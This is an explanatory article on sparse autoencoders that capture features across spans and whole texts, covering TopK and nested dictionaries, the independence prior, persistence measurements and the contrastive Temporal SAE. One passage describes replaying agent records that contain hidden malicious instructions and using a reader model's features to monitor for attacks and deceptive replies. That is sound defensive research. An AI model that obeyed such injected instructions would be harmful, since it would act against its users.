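# Sparse dictionary features for spans and whole sequences of text

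## How a sparse autoencoder reads text one token at a time

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can name. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a model as well as its outputs. A standard SAE handles one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Since 2025, several groups have tried to extend SAEs to sentences, replies in a conversation, documents, and full records of an agent's work. Most of their methods keep the basic encoder and decoder but change the input, the target output, or the training objective.

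### Activations and directions

A language model holds a vector of numbers for every token position at every layer. That vector is the activation. Its length depends on the model: 768 numbers in Pythia-160M and 3,584 in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, two open models that recur in this literature. Most SAEs take their activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the residual stream after layer $\ell$ as

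$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector the model assigns to each token before any processing. The two added terms do different jobs. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position on its own. Attention moves information between positions, and in the models at issue here only from earlier positions to later ones. By the middle layers, then, the activation at "bank" in "they rowed to the bank" can contain something about rowing.

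Researchers first tried to read such vectors one neuron at a time, but found that many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. The usual alternative is to assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions, with each weight giving the strength of one concept. This is called the linear representation hypothesis. Under a second hypothesis, superposition, a model uses far more directions than its vectors have dimensions, which can work if the directions are nearly perpendicular.

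Neither hypothesis is settled. Simple classifiers trained on activations recover many concepts, and adding a direction to a model's activations often changes its output in the expected way, which supports the first hypothesis. But some representations curve or depend on several directions interacting, and Barez and colleagues treat linearity, which SAEs rely on, as an approximation that holds in some settings.

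### The encoder, the decoder and the sparsity budget

Let $x_t$ be the activation at position $t$, with $d$ numbers. The SAE turns it into a longer vector $z_t$ with $m$ numbers, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that:

$$z_t = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x_t + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x}_t = W_{\text{dec}}z_t + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first equation is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Each of the $m$ entries of $z_t$ gives the strength of one feature at that token. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction. The full set of features is the dictionary. In the work on longer spans, dictionaries typically have between 16,000 and 66,000 features.

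Early SAEs minimised

$$\|x_t-\hat{x}_t\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z_t\|_1,$$

the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the active features. The quantity of real interest is how many features are active, but a count has no useful gradient, so the sum of strengths stands in for it. The substitute has a cost. It pushes every strength towards zero, even when the feature is plainly present.

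Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty. Their TopK rule keeps the $k$ largest entries of the encoder's output and sets the rest to zero, so the main loss is the squared error alone and the researcher directly chooses $k$, the sparsity budget. They also added a small auxiliary loss to revive features that had stopped activating. In their tests, up to 90% of a dictionary's features stopped activating without countermeasures, compared with 7% in an SAE of 16 million features trained on GPT-4 with countermeasures.

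A fixed $k$ gives an uninformative token as many active features as an informative one. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead apply the limit to a whole batch. With 4,096 activations in a batch and $k=32$, the rule keeps the 131,072 largest strengths wherever they occur. In their experiments, some activations had a single active feature and others had more than 80. The marker that opens a text, which carries little information, was among those with the fewest. If this rule were used after training, a token's features would vary with the rest of the batch, so a single fixed threshold replaces it, estimated from the smallest strengths that survived selection during training. Nearly all the methods for longer spans use BatchTopK, commonly with $k=20$ or $k=128$.

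The resulting dictionary is one of several possible decompositions. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their features, and the frequent, semantically clear features are the most stable.

### Nested dictionaries

Sparsity also distorts the features themselves. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained a family of SAEs of increasing size on a small language model trained on children's stories. With 300 features, one of them responded to female words in general, including "she", "girl", and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", because a new feature for that name alone responded to it instead. Sparsity favours one active feature over two, and the specialised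 feature's direction can include the general one. This effect is called absorption, and it makes the general feature an unreliable detector of its concept.

Their remedy is to train several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next like Russian dolls. With two levels, where the first block has $h$ of the $m$ features, the loss is

$$\left\|x_t-\hat{x}_t^{(1:h)}\right\|_2^2+\left\|x_t-\hat{x}_t^{(1:m)}\right\|_2^2 .$$

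The first term uses only the first block, so that block must reconstruct the activation as well as possible on its own. This favours broad features in the first block and leaves detail to the other blocks. On the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B, the nested design reduced absorption but made reconstruction slightly worse.

This loss treats each activation separately and ignores time and context, so "general" here means general across individual activations. Later methods can add a further requirement to the first block, such as agreeing between neighbouring tokens, reconstructing the average of a whole reply, or predicting the next passage, while the full dictionary still reconstructs its own input.

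### Two measures of reconstruction

Papers report fidelity as normalised mean squared error (nMSE), where lower is better, or as fraction of variance explained (FVE), where higher is better. Write $\mu$ for the average activation over a data set. Then

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\sum_t\|x_t-\hat{x}_t\|_2^2}{\sum_t\|x_t-\mu\|_2^2}.$$

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than predicting the mean $\mu$ every time. Gao and colleagues compute nMSE by dividing the mean squared error by the error of always predicting the mean. FVE uses the same denominator, so it equals 1 minus their nMSE.

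That conversion does not hold for every paper. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) divides by the average of $\|x\|^2$, which equals the variance plus $\|\mu\|^2$ and is therefore larger than the variance whenever the mean is not zero. If $\|\mu\|^2$ makes up half of that average, an nMSE of 0.10 by this definition becomes 0.20 when the error is divided by the variance, and the FVE is 0.80, not 0.90. The denominators need to be checked before figures from different papers are compared.

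Fidelity is also a limited guide to whether features are useful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly by storing each one separately, but it would explain nothing. Small errors can matter too. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-feature SAE, GPT-4's predictions worsened to the level of a model trained with 10% of its compute.

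### How features get their descriptions

Training produces features as numbered directions, without labels. To label a feature, researchers usually collect the passages on which it is most active and ask a language model what those passages have in common. Der and colleagues give Anthropic's Claude the top 25 examples for each feature; for a per-token SAE, the prompt marks the individual tokens where the feature was strongly active. Researchers commonly check a label by having a model use it to predict where the feature will be active in other text, then scoring the predictions.

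Such labels tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation covering every use of "stop" still scored well under an earlier method, which mostly rewarded labels for covering the feature's activations and penalised false alarms only lightly. A label such as "backtracking in an argument" is best treated as a hypothesis based on the strongest examples, and it may fit weaker ones badly.

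### Where independence enters

Over a text of $T$ tokens, the training objective is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\|x_t-\hat{x}_t\|_2^2+\lambda R(z_t)\Big),$$

with $R$ standing for whatever sparsity penalty the design uses. Each term involves one position. No term contains both $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$, so putting the positions in a different order leaves the loss unchanged. Training code commonly does reorder them, mixing activations from many documents in a batch. Even Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, whose method needs neighbouring tokens together, load the activations in adjacent pairs and then shuffle the pairs.

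Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, put the point in terms of probability. Minimising error plus a penalty amounts to finding the most probable codes under some prior assumption about what codes look like. Because the penalties add up over positions, the prior multiplies:

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T)\propto\prod_{t=1}^{T}e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}.$$

Under a product of identical factors, the codes are independent and have the same distribution at every position in the text. The hundredth token should therefore need about as many features as the first, no matter how much context comes before it.

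During BatchTopK training, the features kept for a token depend partly on the other tokens in the batch, because only the largest activations across the whole batch are kept. This selection ignores which tokens were neighbours, and after training, a fixed threshold replaces it.

An independence assumption still allows neighbouring codes to share features. If two adjacent activations both contain a strong component for plant biology, the encoder may well activate the same feature for both. The objective doesn't reward this repetition, and it penalises every active feature. The vector that the SAE receives, $x_t$, already contains context because attention has brought in information from earlier text. Lubana and colleagues found that preceding activations account for much of the variance in the current one. But nothing in the standard design encourages the SAE to give that context its own features,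 separate from those for the current word.

### Three sentences about bees

This example uses the passage "Bees collect nectar from flowers. They carry it back to the hive. There it slowly turns into honey." If every word and every full stop is one token, the passage has 21 tokens. We assume that a TopK SAE with $k=3$ has a feature for bees and honey. The numbers below are invented, but the selection rule is the one a TopK SAE actually uses.

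| Token | Topic feature before selection | Third-largest strength at this token | Topic feature after selection | Other features kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bees | 5.0 | 3.1 | active | plural animal nouns; first word of a text |
| They | 1.8 | 2.6 | zero | the word "they"; start of a sentence; plural subject |
| carry | 1.9 | 2.9 | zero | verbs of transport; present tense; object to follow |
| hive | 4.4 | 3.0 | active | noun after "the"; end of a sentence |
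| it (third sentence) | 2.1 | 2.4 | zero | the word "it"; singular subject; verb to follow |
| honey | 4.7 | 3.2 | active | foods; end of a sentence |

The topic is present in the activation at every token. At "They" it has a strength of 1.8, but the rule sets it to zero because three features for grammar and wording are stronger. A BatchTopK threshold of 2.5 would give the same on-and-off pattern. To find out what the passage is about, a reader has to pick one intermittent feature out of a list that is mostly parts of speech and sentence positions.

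Real dictionaries behave similarly. Bhalla and colleagues cite a published Gemma-2-2B feature described as "The" at the start of sentences. They also ran a nested SAE over a text joined from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and the Bhagavad Gita. Its most active features changed almost from token to token and did not clearly show where one passage ended and the next began. This is only one example, and the researchers who chose it were proposing an alternative.

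The number of active entries to inspect grows in proportion to the length of the text, as does the size of any graph that traces how features at one token influence those at another. The bee passage has 63 active entries with $k=3$ and would have 420 with $k=20$. With $k=128$, the value Der and colleagues use, a 351-token reply has about 45,000. Many of these entries are repeats of the same feature, so the number of distinct features grows more slowly.

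### The model that wrote the text and the model that reads it

An SAE describes the activations of the model it was trained on, which may not be the model that wrote the text. If researchers feed a model its own earlier output together with everything that preceded it, they recover essentially the activations the model had while writing. The SAE's features may then help explain why the model wrote what it did. To show that a feature contributed, researchers need a further test, such as changing the feature's strength and seeing whether the output changes.

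Often a second model, the reader model, processes text that came from elsewhere. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) replayed records of agents running on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct through the much smaller Gemma-2-2B and examined Gemma's features. Some of the agents had encountered malicious instructions hidden in the material they were handling. The features show what Gemma represents when it processes a record. Changing them altered Gemma's answer when the researchers asked it whether an attack had occurred, but Luo and colleagues say this does not establish any effect on the original agent's actions.

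A reader model can still be a useful monitor, and it is the only option when the system under study does not expose its activations. But when one of the reader model's features for deceptive replies is active, it indicates that the text resembles what the reader model has learned to group as deceptive. The system that wrote the text may have produced it through a quite different process.

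## Evidence that information persists across tokens

In the bee passage, the topic feature switched off at "They" even though the activation there still contained the topic. The numbers in that example were invented, so it shows only that a per-token SAE can break up a signal that lasts over many tokens. It doesn't show whether real models carry such signals from token to token, or how much a real SAE loses by not using them.

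### Spurious localization

In an informal argument from 2024, the problem is called "spurious localization". Many properties of a text, such as its language or subject, hold equally at every token in a region. An SAE with a penalty on feature strengths is penalized again at each token where such a feature is active. At some tokens the feature improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty, and at others it doesn't, so it turns on and off inside a region where the property never changes. A person who looks at the strongest examples labels the feature by what the texts have in common, which doesn't explain why it is active at only some tokens within each text.

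A small calculation shows when this happens. Suppose a feature's direction has length one and overlaps no other active feature, and the activation contains an amount $c$ of it. The best strength $z$ minimises

$$(c-z)^2+\lambda z, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad z=\max(0,\;c-\lambda/2).$$

With $\lambda=2$, an amount of 1.3 gives a strength of 0.3 and an amount of 0.9 gives zero, so a modest dip in the signal switches the feature off. But if a topic contributed a steady 1.3, its feature would stay on at every token, even with the penalty. The feature flickers only if the signal varies or, in a TopK SAE, if the competition from other features varies.

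The same argument came with a proposal for an encoder and decoder that both look back at earlier tokens. The encoder would activate a feature for "this text is in English" once, where the language first becomes clear, and the decoder would keep adding that feature's direction to later reconstructions. If the text switched to Cantonese, one or more features would mark the change at that point. The features at each token would represent what is new there, leaving the rest of the sparsity budget for other things. However, an encoder and decoder that combine positions might perform hidden calculations of their own, which researchers would also have to interpret.

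Attention reads many positions at once, so the model may be able to resolve a vector that looks ambiguous in isolation. The argument for treating a single position as the natural unit applies only to the MLPs, which read one position at a time.

The case for dictionary features that cover spans or whole sequences depends on successive activations being highly redundant. A feature for "in the middle of a long English passage" seems very unlikely to be followed at the next token by the same feature for Chinese. In 2024 this redundancy was still an intuition and had not been measured.

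### The independence prior

Lubana and colleagues interpret the SAE objective as assuming a prior in which the codes at different positions are independent. If the objective penalizes the sum of feature strengths with weight $\lambda$, the prior on each feature's strength $z$ is proportional to $e^{-\lambda z}$, whether or not the feature was active one token earlier.

A prior that favored continuity would instead penalize changes in a feature's strength. If a topic feature has a strength of 2 for ten tokens, the independent prior gives it a total penalty of $20\lambda$. A prior that penalized each unit of change by $\lambda$ would add $2\lambda$ when the topic began and $2\lambda$ when it ended. The proposal for features that set a flag and then stop firing amounts to this second kind of prior.

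Lubana and colleagues also derive a geometric consequence for activations that lie on a smooth surface. They prove that if the surface around some point extends in at least as many directions as the sparsity budget allows features, an SAE with low error must use different sets of features for points that are arbitrarily close together. Intuitively, a fixed set of $k$ features can only reach a flat region of $k$ dimensions, so it cannot cover a neighbourhood that varies in more directions. They give the example of a chat about someone's week, where activations for the days might form a curve that the SAE cuts into unrelated pieces.

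An SAE can still repeat a feature at neighbouring tokens when the feature fits both activations. How much the prior hurts the SAE in practice therefore depends on the structure of the activations.

### Measurements on whole activations

Lubana and colleagues report three statistics for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, measured at layers about halfway through each model on texts from the Pile, a large mixed corpus of mostly English documents.

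The first analysis measures how much of an activation lies in the space spanned by the activations before it. After subtracting the mean, it projects each activation onto that space and computes the share of variance retained. With 500 tokens of context, the share reached up to 80%, far more than chance would produce. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so 500 random directions would capture about 22% of the variance.

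Even so, the 80% figure overstates how far context determines the next activation. The projection's coefficients are fitted to the current activation, so the result shows that earlier activations can be combined to express most of it, which is weaker than showing that they predict it. Activations also vary much more in some directions than in others, and 500 activations from an unrelated document would cover many of the directions with the most variation. The conference version of Lubana and colleagues' paper compares the result with random directions and a first-token baseline. A comparison with context from another document would have been more informative.

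The paper's second statistic is the cosine similarity between activations a fixed number of tokens apart. In a stationary process, this would depend only on the distance between the tokens. In both models it also depended on their position in the text, so the activations are non-stationary. The paper compares the real data with an artificial version whose similarity is nearly constant across positions. That version was made by averaging over positions, which made this result almost inevitable, so the evidence for non-stationarity is the variation in the real data.

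The third concerns the growth of dimensionality. At each position $t$, they took activations from $M$ different texts, scaled them to length one, and computed

$$\hat d_t=\left(\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left(x_t^{(i)}\cdot x_t^{(j)}\right)^2\right)^{-1}.$$

The result is about $k$ if the activations spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions, and 1 if they all point the same way. It rose steadily with position in both models but stayed nearly constant when the researchers shuffled the positions within each text. They conclude that activations become denser as context accumulates, and that explaining later tokens takes more concepts.

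That conclusion needs a further assumption, because $\hat d_t$ compares different texts and does not count the concepts in any one activation. If every activation contained exactly one concept, drawn at random from 400 perpendicular ones, the formula would give about 400, yet a single active feature would reconstruct each activation perfectly. The value would also be expected to rise if texts resemble each other near the start and diverge later, even with the same number of concepts per token. A rising value is therefore compatible with a growing need for features but doesn't demonstrate one, and it can't show that the condition in the geometric result holds for real SAEs.

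Lubana and colleagues tested more directly what standard SAEs keep. They split the activations from short children's stories into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part, then measured whether pairs of tokens that were similar in each part were also similar in the SAE codes. On a scale where 1 means identical structure, three standard SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37 against the slow part and 0.54 against the fast part. The codes match the fast part more closely, but they still keep a good deal of the slow structure.

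This evidence may apply mainly to the middle layers of a model. The researchers' method separates out the part of each activation that context can predict. That part dominated at the middle layers, but not when they trained the method at a layer about 81% of the way through Llama-3.1-8B. They suggest that late layers discard context that is no longer useful for choosing the next token, and that standard SAEs may suit those layers well.

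### Persistence of individual features

Luo and colleagues tracked individual features across tokens, because correlations between whole activations cannot show which features persist. They used BatchTopK and nested SAEs that they had trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B without any objective that involves time.

Let $d_j$ be the decoder direction of feature $j$, scaled to length one, and let $p_j^{(t)}=d_j^\top x_t$ be the amount of the activation that lies along it. This quantity exists at every token, including those where the SAE has set the feature to zero. Let $z_{t,j}$ be the feature's strength at token $t$. Empirical persistence at a lag of $\tau$ tokens is

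$$R_j(\tau)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[p_j^{(t+\tau)}\mid z_{t,j}>0\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[p_j^{(t)}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[p_j^{(t)}\mid z_{t,j}>0\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[p_j^{(t)}\right]}.$$

The denominator is how far the signal rises above its usual level when the feature is active, and the numerator is how much of that rise remains $\tau$ tokens later. If the usual level is 0.5, the level at active tokens is 4.5, and the level 16 tokens later is 1.5, then $R_j(16)=1/4$. A value of 1 means the signal hasn't faded, and 0 means it has returned to its usual level.

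Some persistence would appear within any sentence, so the researchers built control documents by joining sentences from different Pile documents, never placing two sentences from the same source side by side. Each sentence is coherent, but the combined document has no continuing subject. The researchers then measured persistence at lags from 1 to 512 tokens, excluding features that were active too rarely to give reliable averages.

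In natural documents, the median persistence stayed clearly above zero at 512 tokens. In the spliced documents, it fell to about zero well before that. A power-law fit, in which persistence at a distance of $\tau$ tokens is proportional to $\tau^{-\beta}$, gave $\beta\approx0.32$ for natural text and 0.87 to 0.92 for spliced text. Under these fits, a tenfold increase in distance leaves 48% of the persistence in natural text and 12 to 13% in spliced text.

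The control makes it hard to attribute the long tail to grammar or other effects within a sentence. The model may carry information forward from the token where the feature was active, or the document may keep returning to the subject and raise the signal again each time. Splicing removes both effects, so the control cannot distinguish between them. Decoder directions can also overlap, so a related feature, such as one for flowers, might keep the signal for bees raised.

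### Whether past features improve the reconstruction

Luo and colleagues also tested whether earlier features contain something that the SAE leaves out of its current reconstruction. They kept the SAE fixed and added a contribution from the features active $\tau$ tokens before:

$$\hat{x}_t^{\text{ctx}}=\hat{x}_t+W_{\text{dec}}\left(w_\tau\odot z_{t-\tau}\right).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so each feature has a single weight and can contribute only along its own direction. The researchers fitted the weights on 200 documents and measured the remaining error on 100 others. In the control, they reconstructed the same activations but took the past features from the spliced text.

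| Model and SAE | Error removed at the shortest lag, 1 token | Error removed at a longer lag |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 0.89% | 0.22% at 32 tokens |
| Pythia-160M, nested | 0.61% | 0.13% at 32 tokens |
| Gemma-2-2B, both types | about 0.40% | about 0.02% at 16 tokens |

The correction made the error very slightly worse when it used features from the spliced text, so the improvement depends on having the true document. At a lag of one token, 76 to 91% of the fitted weights were positive. This means that for most features, if the feature was recently active, the SAE tends to reconstruct too little along its direction at the current token. Spurious localization would produce this error, since the signal continues after the SAE has dropped the feature. But the test doesn't distinguish tokens where the feature is off from tokens where it is on but too weak, and the weak activations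 may account for some of the effect.

The gains are also tiny, because they are percentages of the leftover error, and the BatchTopK SAE on Pythia-160M already explains about 94% of the variance. Removing 0.89% of the remaining 6% recovers roughly 0.05% of the total. This correction uses a single lag and no interaction between features, so a more flexible one might recover more. But it would probably not recover much, because the current activation already contains context, and the SAE reconstructs much of it from that activation alone. Longer units might make this context easier to read, which is a better argument for them than reducing reconstruction error.

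### Information that gathers at particular tokens

A feature can represent something named by several tokens and still be active at only one of them. Because attention runs only backwards, a model often can't identify a thing until its description is complete. The first two tokens of "Martin Luther King" fit a German reformer just as well, so a feature representing the civil rights leader can reasonably become active only at the third. Spreading the feature over the whole name would wrongly imply that the model had identified him from the first token.

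Punctuation can play a similar role for sentences. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025), researchers set the activations of selected tokens to zero and checked whether the model could still answer a question. In layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2, performance stayed high when they erased almost everything except full stops and question marks, but collapsed when they erased only those marks. So by these layers GPT-2 had gathered the information it needed at a few positions. The pattern was much less consistent in other models. In a DeepSeek model, punctuation was sufficient in the first and last layers and necessary only in the first. In a Gemma model, it was sufficient in three layers but necessary in none of them, which suggests that other tokens held the same information.

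*LLM-Microscope* (2025) provides weaker evidence that information persists across tokens. Deleting punctuation and common function words from the input consistently lowered scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and BABILong-4k, a test of reasoning over long texts. The paper concludes that models often store context at these "filler" tokens. However, deletion also makes the text harder to parse, which alone could lower the scores.

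This means that an SAE feature active only at a full stop may describe the whole preceding sentence. Luo and colleagues found something similar when they trained SAEs whose features retain a fading memory of past activity. The features with the longest memories were active disproportionately often at punctuation and conjunctions, and their activations, before the memory smoothed them, fluctuated more than those of standard SAEs.

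Other features respond to events. An argument may contradict itself at a single word, and a feature for contradiction could correctly be inactive before and after it. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding text that activates chosen features, sorts its SAE features by how widely their activity spreads. Its categories add up to 87 local features, 62 regional and 58 global. The selection may not be representative, so these counts don't reliably measure the proportions in a whole dictionary, but all three kinds clearly exist.

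The independence prior may not be the reason so many features track individual words. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) found that many features in one published family of SAEs mostly reflect simple statistics of the input. Dooms and Wilhelm suspect an imbalance in the training data. In a post on *Tokenized SAEs*, they explain that any given word or pair of words appears far more often than any specific wider context, so an SAE gains more by learning the words and pairs. They add a lookup table that supplies a fixed vector for each token, which frees the features to represent other things and requires no link between positions. If they are right, an SAE that could use earlier tokens would still have some of the bias towards wording, unless its training also dealt with the imbalance.

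Per-token SAEs do learn some long-running features. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied features that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, mainly in published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. When the directions of these features were removed from the activations, a new SAE trained on the result learned almost no dense features, so the dense features reflect the model's activations rather than an accident of SAE training. Some of them track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others, mostly in the middle layers, stay active over long stretches and come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, with one replacing the other when the subject changes.

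The meaning of these pairs seems to depend on the document. A pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model along each direction and had a second model judge whether the resulting text matched the examples for one feature or the other. For this pair, the second model found the match unclear in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same document, and in 71% when they came from elsewhere. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the pair has a general meaning that is hard to put into words. But if the direction marks whichever subject is current, it persists in the way the 2024 argument described, and no single label drawn from its strongest examples could be correct.

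## Training features to agree between neighbouring tokens

The standard SAE objective gives no reward for keeping a feature active from one token to the next. The most direct remedy is to add such a reward during training. Bhalla and colleagues do this in the Temporal SAE, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The encoder and decoder stay as they were, and a new term in the loss compares the codes of adjacent tokens. That comparison happens only in training. Afterwards the encoder reads one activation at a time, like any per-token SAE, so its features have no memory of their own. (Lubana and colleagues have used the name "Temporal SAE" for their own, different method.)

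### Slow and fast variables

The method rests on a simple picture of how people produce language. At each token, a speaker draws on the preceding words, on high-level variables $h_t$ such as meaning and intent, and on low-level variables $l_t$ such as the grammatical gender of the current word. Bhalla and colleagues assume that the high-level variables barely change within a sequence, so $h_t\approx h_{t'}$ for any two of its tokens. They also assume that the activation is a sum,

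$$x_t=g_H(h_t)+g_L(l_t),$$

where the first part alone comes close to $x_t$ and the second adds the remaining detail. In their example, "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy", a feature for plant biology should stay active for the whole sentence. A feature for plural nouns should be active only at words such as "plants".

Both assumptions are strong. A long text can change subject, and a speaker can change their mind halfway through a sentence.

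The dictionary is split the same way. It has about 16,000 features, and the first 20%, roughly 3,300, form the high-level block. Training uses the two-level nested loss described earlier, with the high-level block as the inner dictionary. It does not constrain how the low-level features change over time. The published formula gives the two reconstruction errors equal weight. Two later implementations, by Luo and colleagues and in *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), weight the high-level error by 0.2 and the other by 0.8.

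### The contrastive loss

Each training batch contains $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens, shuffled so that most pairs come from different texts. Let $S_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the high-level code of the current token in pair $i$ and that of the previous token in pair $j$. Cosine similarity is high when two codes contain the same features in the same proportions, whatever their overall strength. Feature strengths are never negative, so it lies between 0 and 1. The contrastive loss is

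$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{S_{ij}}}-\frac1N\sum_{j}\log\frac{e^{S_{jj}}}{\sum_i e^{S_{ij}}},$$

which the researchers add to the nested loss with a weight of 1. The first half is low when each current token resembles its own predecessor more than it resembles the other previous tokens in the batch. The second half makes the same comparison starting from the previous token.

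Suppose a batch has two pairs, one from the passage about bees and one from a report of a trial, with these invented similarities:

| | Previous token, bees | Previous token, trial |
|---|---|---|
| Current token, bees | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Current token, trial | 0.3 | 0.6 |

For the current token about bees, the fraction is $e^{0.8}/(e^{0.8}+e^{0.2})=0.65$, and its negative logarithm is 0.44. For the current token about the trial, the fraction is 0.57 and its negative logarithm is 0.55. The first half of the loss is the average of the two logarithms, 0.50. The second half uses the columns instead of the rows and averages 0.47 and 0.51 to get 0.49, so the total is 0.99. If training reduced the two mismatched similarities to zero and left the matched ones unchanged, the total would fall to 0.81.

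The mismatched pairs are included to rule out a useless solution in which the encoder gives every token in every text the same high-level code. All four similarities would then be 1, which would give the lowest possible value for a loss that rewarded only agreement. Under the contrastive loss, every fraction would be one half and the total would be 1.39, worse than in the example. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), which uses Temporal SAEs, gives the same reason for pushing different examples apart. The nested loss also discourages a constant code, because the high-level block has to reconstruct activations that differ. Without the mismatched pairs, the codes would therefore probably become less varied, but not identical.

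In an appendix, Bhalla and colleagues suggest a simpler loss for future work, based on the fact that sparse codes from different texts usually have little in common. When similarities are small, each half of the loss is approximately

$$\log N-\text{(average matched similarity)}+\text{(average similarity over all pairs)}.$$

In the example this gives $0.69-0.70+0.475\approx0.47$, close to the true values of 0.50 and 0.49. The approximation also shows that the method is biased towards features that distinguish one text from another. A feature that is equally active in every text raises both averages equally, so it does not reduce the approximate loss. In a mostly English corpus, the contrastive loss therefore gives very little encouragement to a feature for "this text is in English", even though that was the original example of a property that a per-token SAE breaks up.

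### Probes for topic, passage and part of speech

Bhalla and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs with $k=20$ at layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They compared them with a BatchTopK SAE and with a nested SAE that had the same 20% and 80% blocks. The nested SAE is the more informative comparison because it is in effect a Temporal SAE without the contrastive term.

The main test used 20 tokens from each of a set of MMLU questions. Each token had three labels: the question's subject area, such as European history or professional medicine, to represent topic; the question's identity, to represent the source passage; and the token's part of speech, assigned by an automatic tagger. Probes were trained to predict each label from 1, 5, 10 or 20 features, or from the whole dictionary. The Temporal SAE did clearly better than both alternatives on topic and source passage, and lost little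 or nothing on part of speech. The pattern held in both models and also appeared on Wikipedia and on a web corpus sorted by domain.

Probing the two blocks separately showed that the high-level block held more of the topic and passage information, while part-of-speech information was split about equally between them. In the nested SAE, the first block held nearly all the useful information of every kind. So the contrastive loss led the low-level block to carry useful information, but it did not keep part-of-speech information out of the high-level block.

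The training loss already rewards codes that match a token to its own text, so the source-passage result is less impressive than it looks. Topic is a better test because training never used subject labels, although questions on the same subject also share vocabulary. The researchers count intent as a high-level variable, but none of the three labels measures it.

The exact probe figures in the paper are differences between variants of the method, measured on Pythia-160M with probes that use five features:

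| Change to the Temporal SAE | Topic | Source passage | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner token drawn at random from fewer than 25 tokens back | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| High-level block enlarged to 50% | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| High-level block reduced to 10% | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Contrastive loss replaced by a penalty on the squared distance between neighbours' codes | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

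In the first row, the loss pulls together tokens that may be a sentence apart. The features became much better at identifying the individual passage and worse at grammar, while the topic score barely changed. It should have risen if the longer reach made the features more semantic. The researchers suggest that this version may suit some applications better.

The last row tests the role of the mismatched pairs by using a distance penalty, which only pulls codes together. Accuracy fell for both topic and passage, and the high-level features became less smooth. But some of the loss in accuracy could come from a second difference, since squared distance, unlike cosine similarity, depends on the overall strength of the codes.

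### Smoothness and its cost

To measure smoothness, Bhalla and colleagues take each feature that is active somewhere in a sequence, find its largest change in strength between adjacent tokens, and divide that by the change in the activation at that step. They average the result over features, then over sequences. Lower values mean smoother features.

| Model and SAE | All features | High-level block | Low-level block | FVE |
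|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, Temporal | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-160M, nested | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 0.13 | – | – | 0.95 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Temporal | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2-2B, nested | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 0.13 | – | – | 0.76 |

The contrastive loss hardly makes the dictionary as a whole smoother. It mostly sorts features, putting the steadier ones in the high-level block and the less steady ones in the other. The size of the effect depends on the measure. A wavelet analysis, which compares rapid with gradual variation, gave the high-level block a score of 3.85, against 7.94 for the nested SAE. A Fourier analysis making the same comparison gave 0.75 against 0.77.

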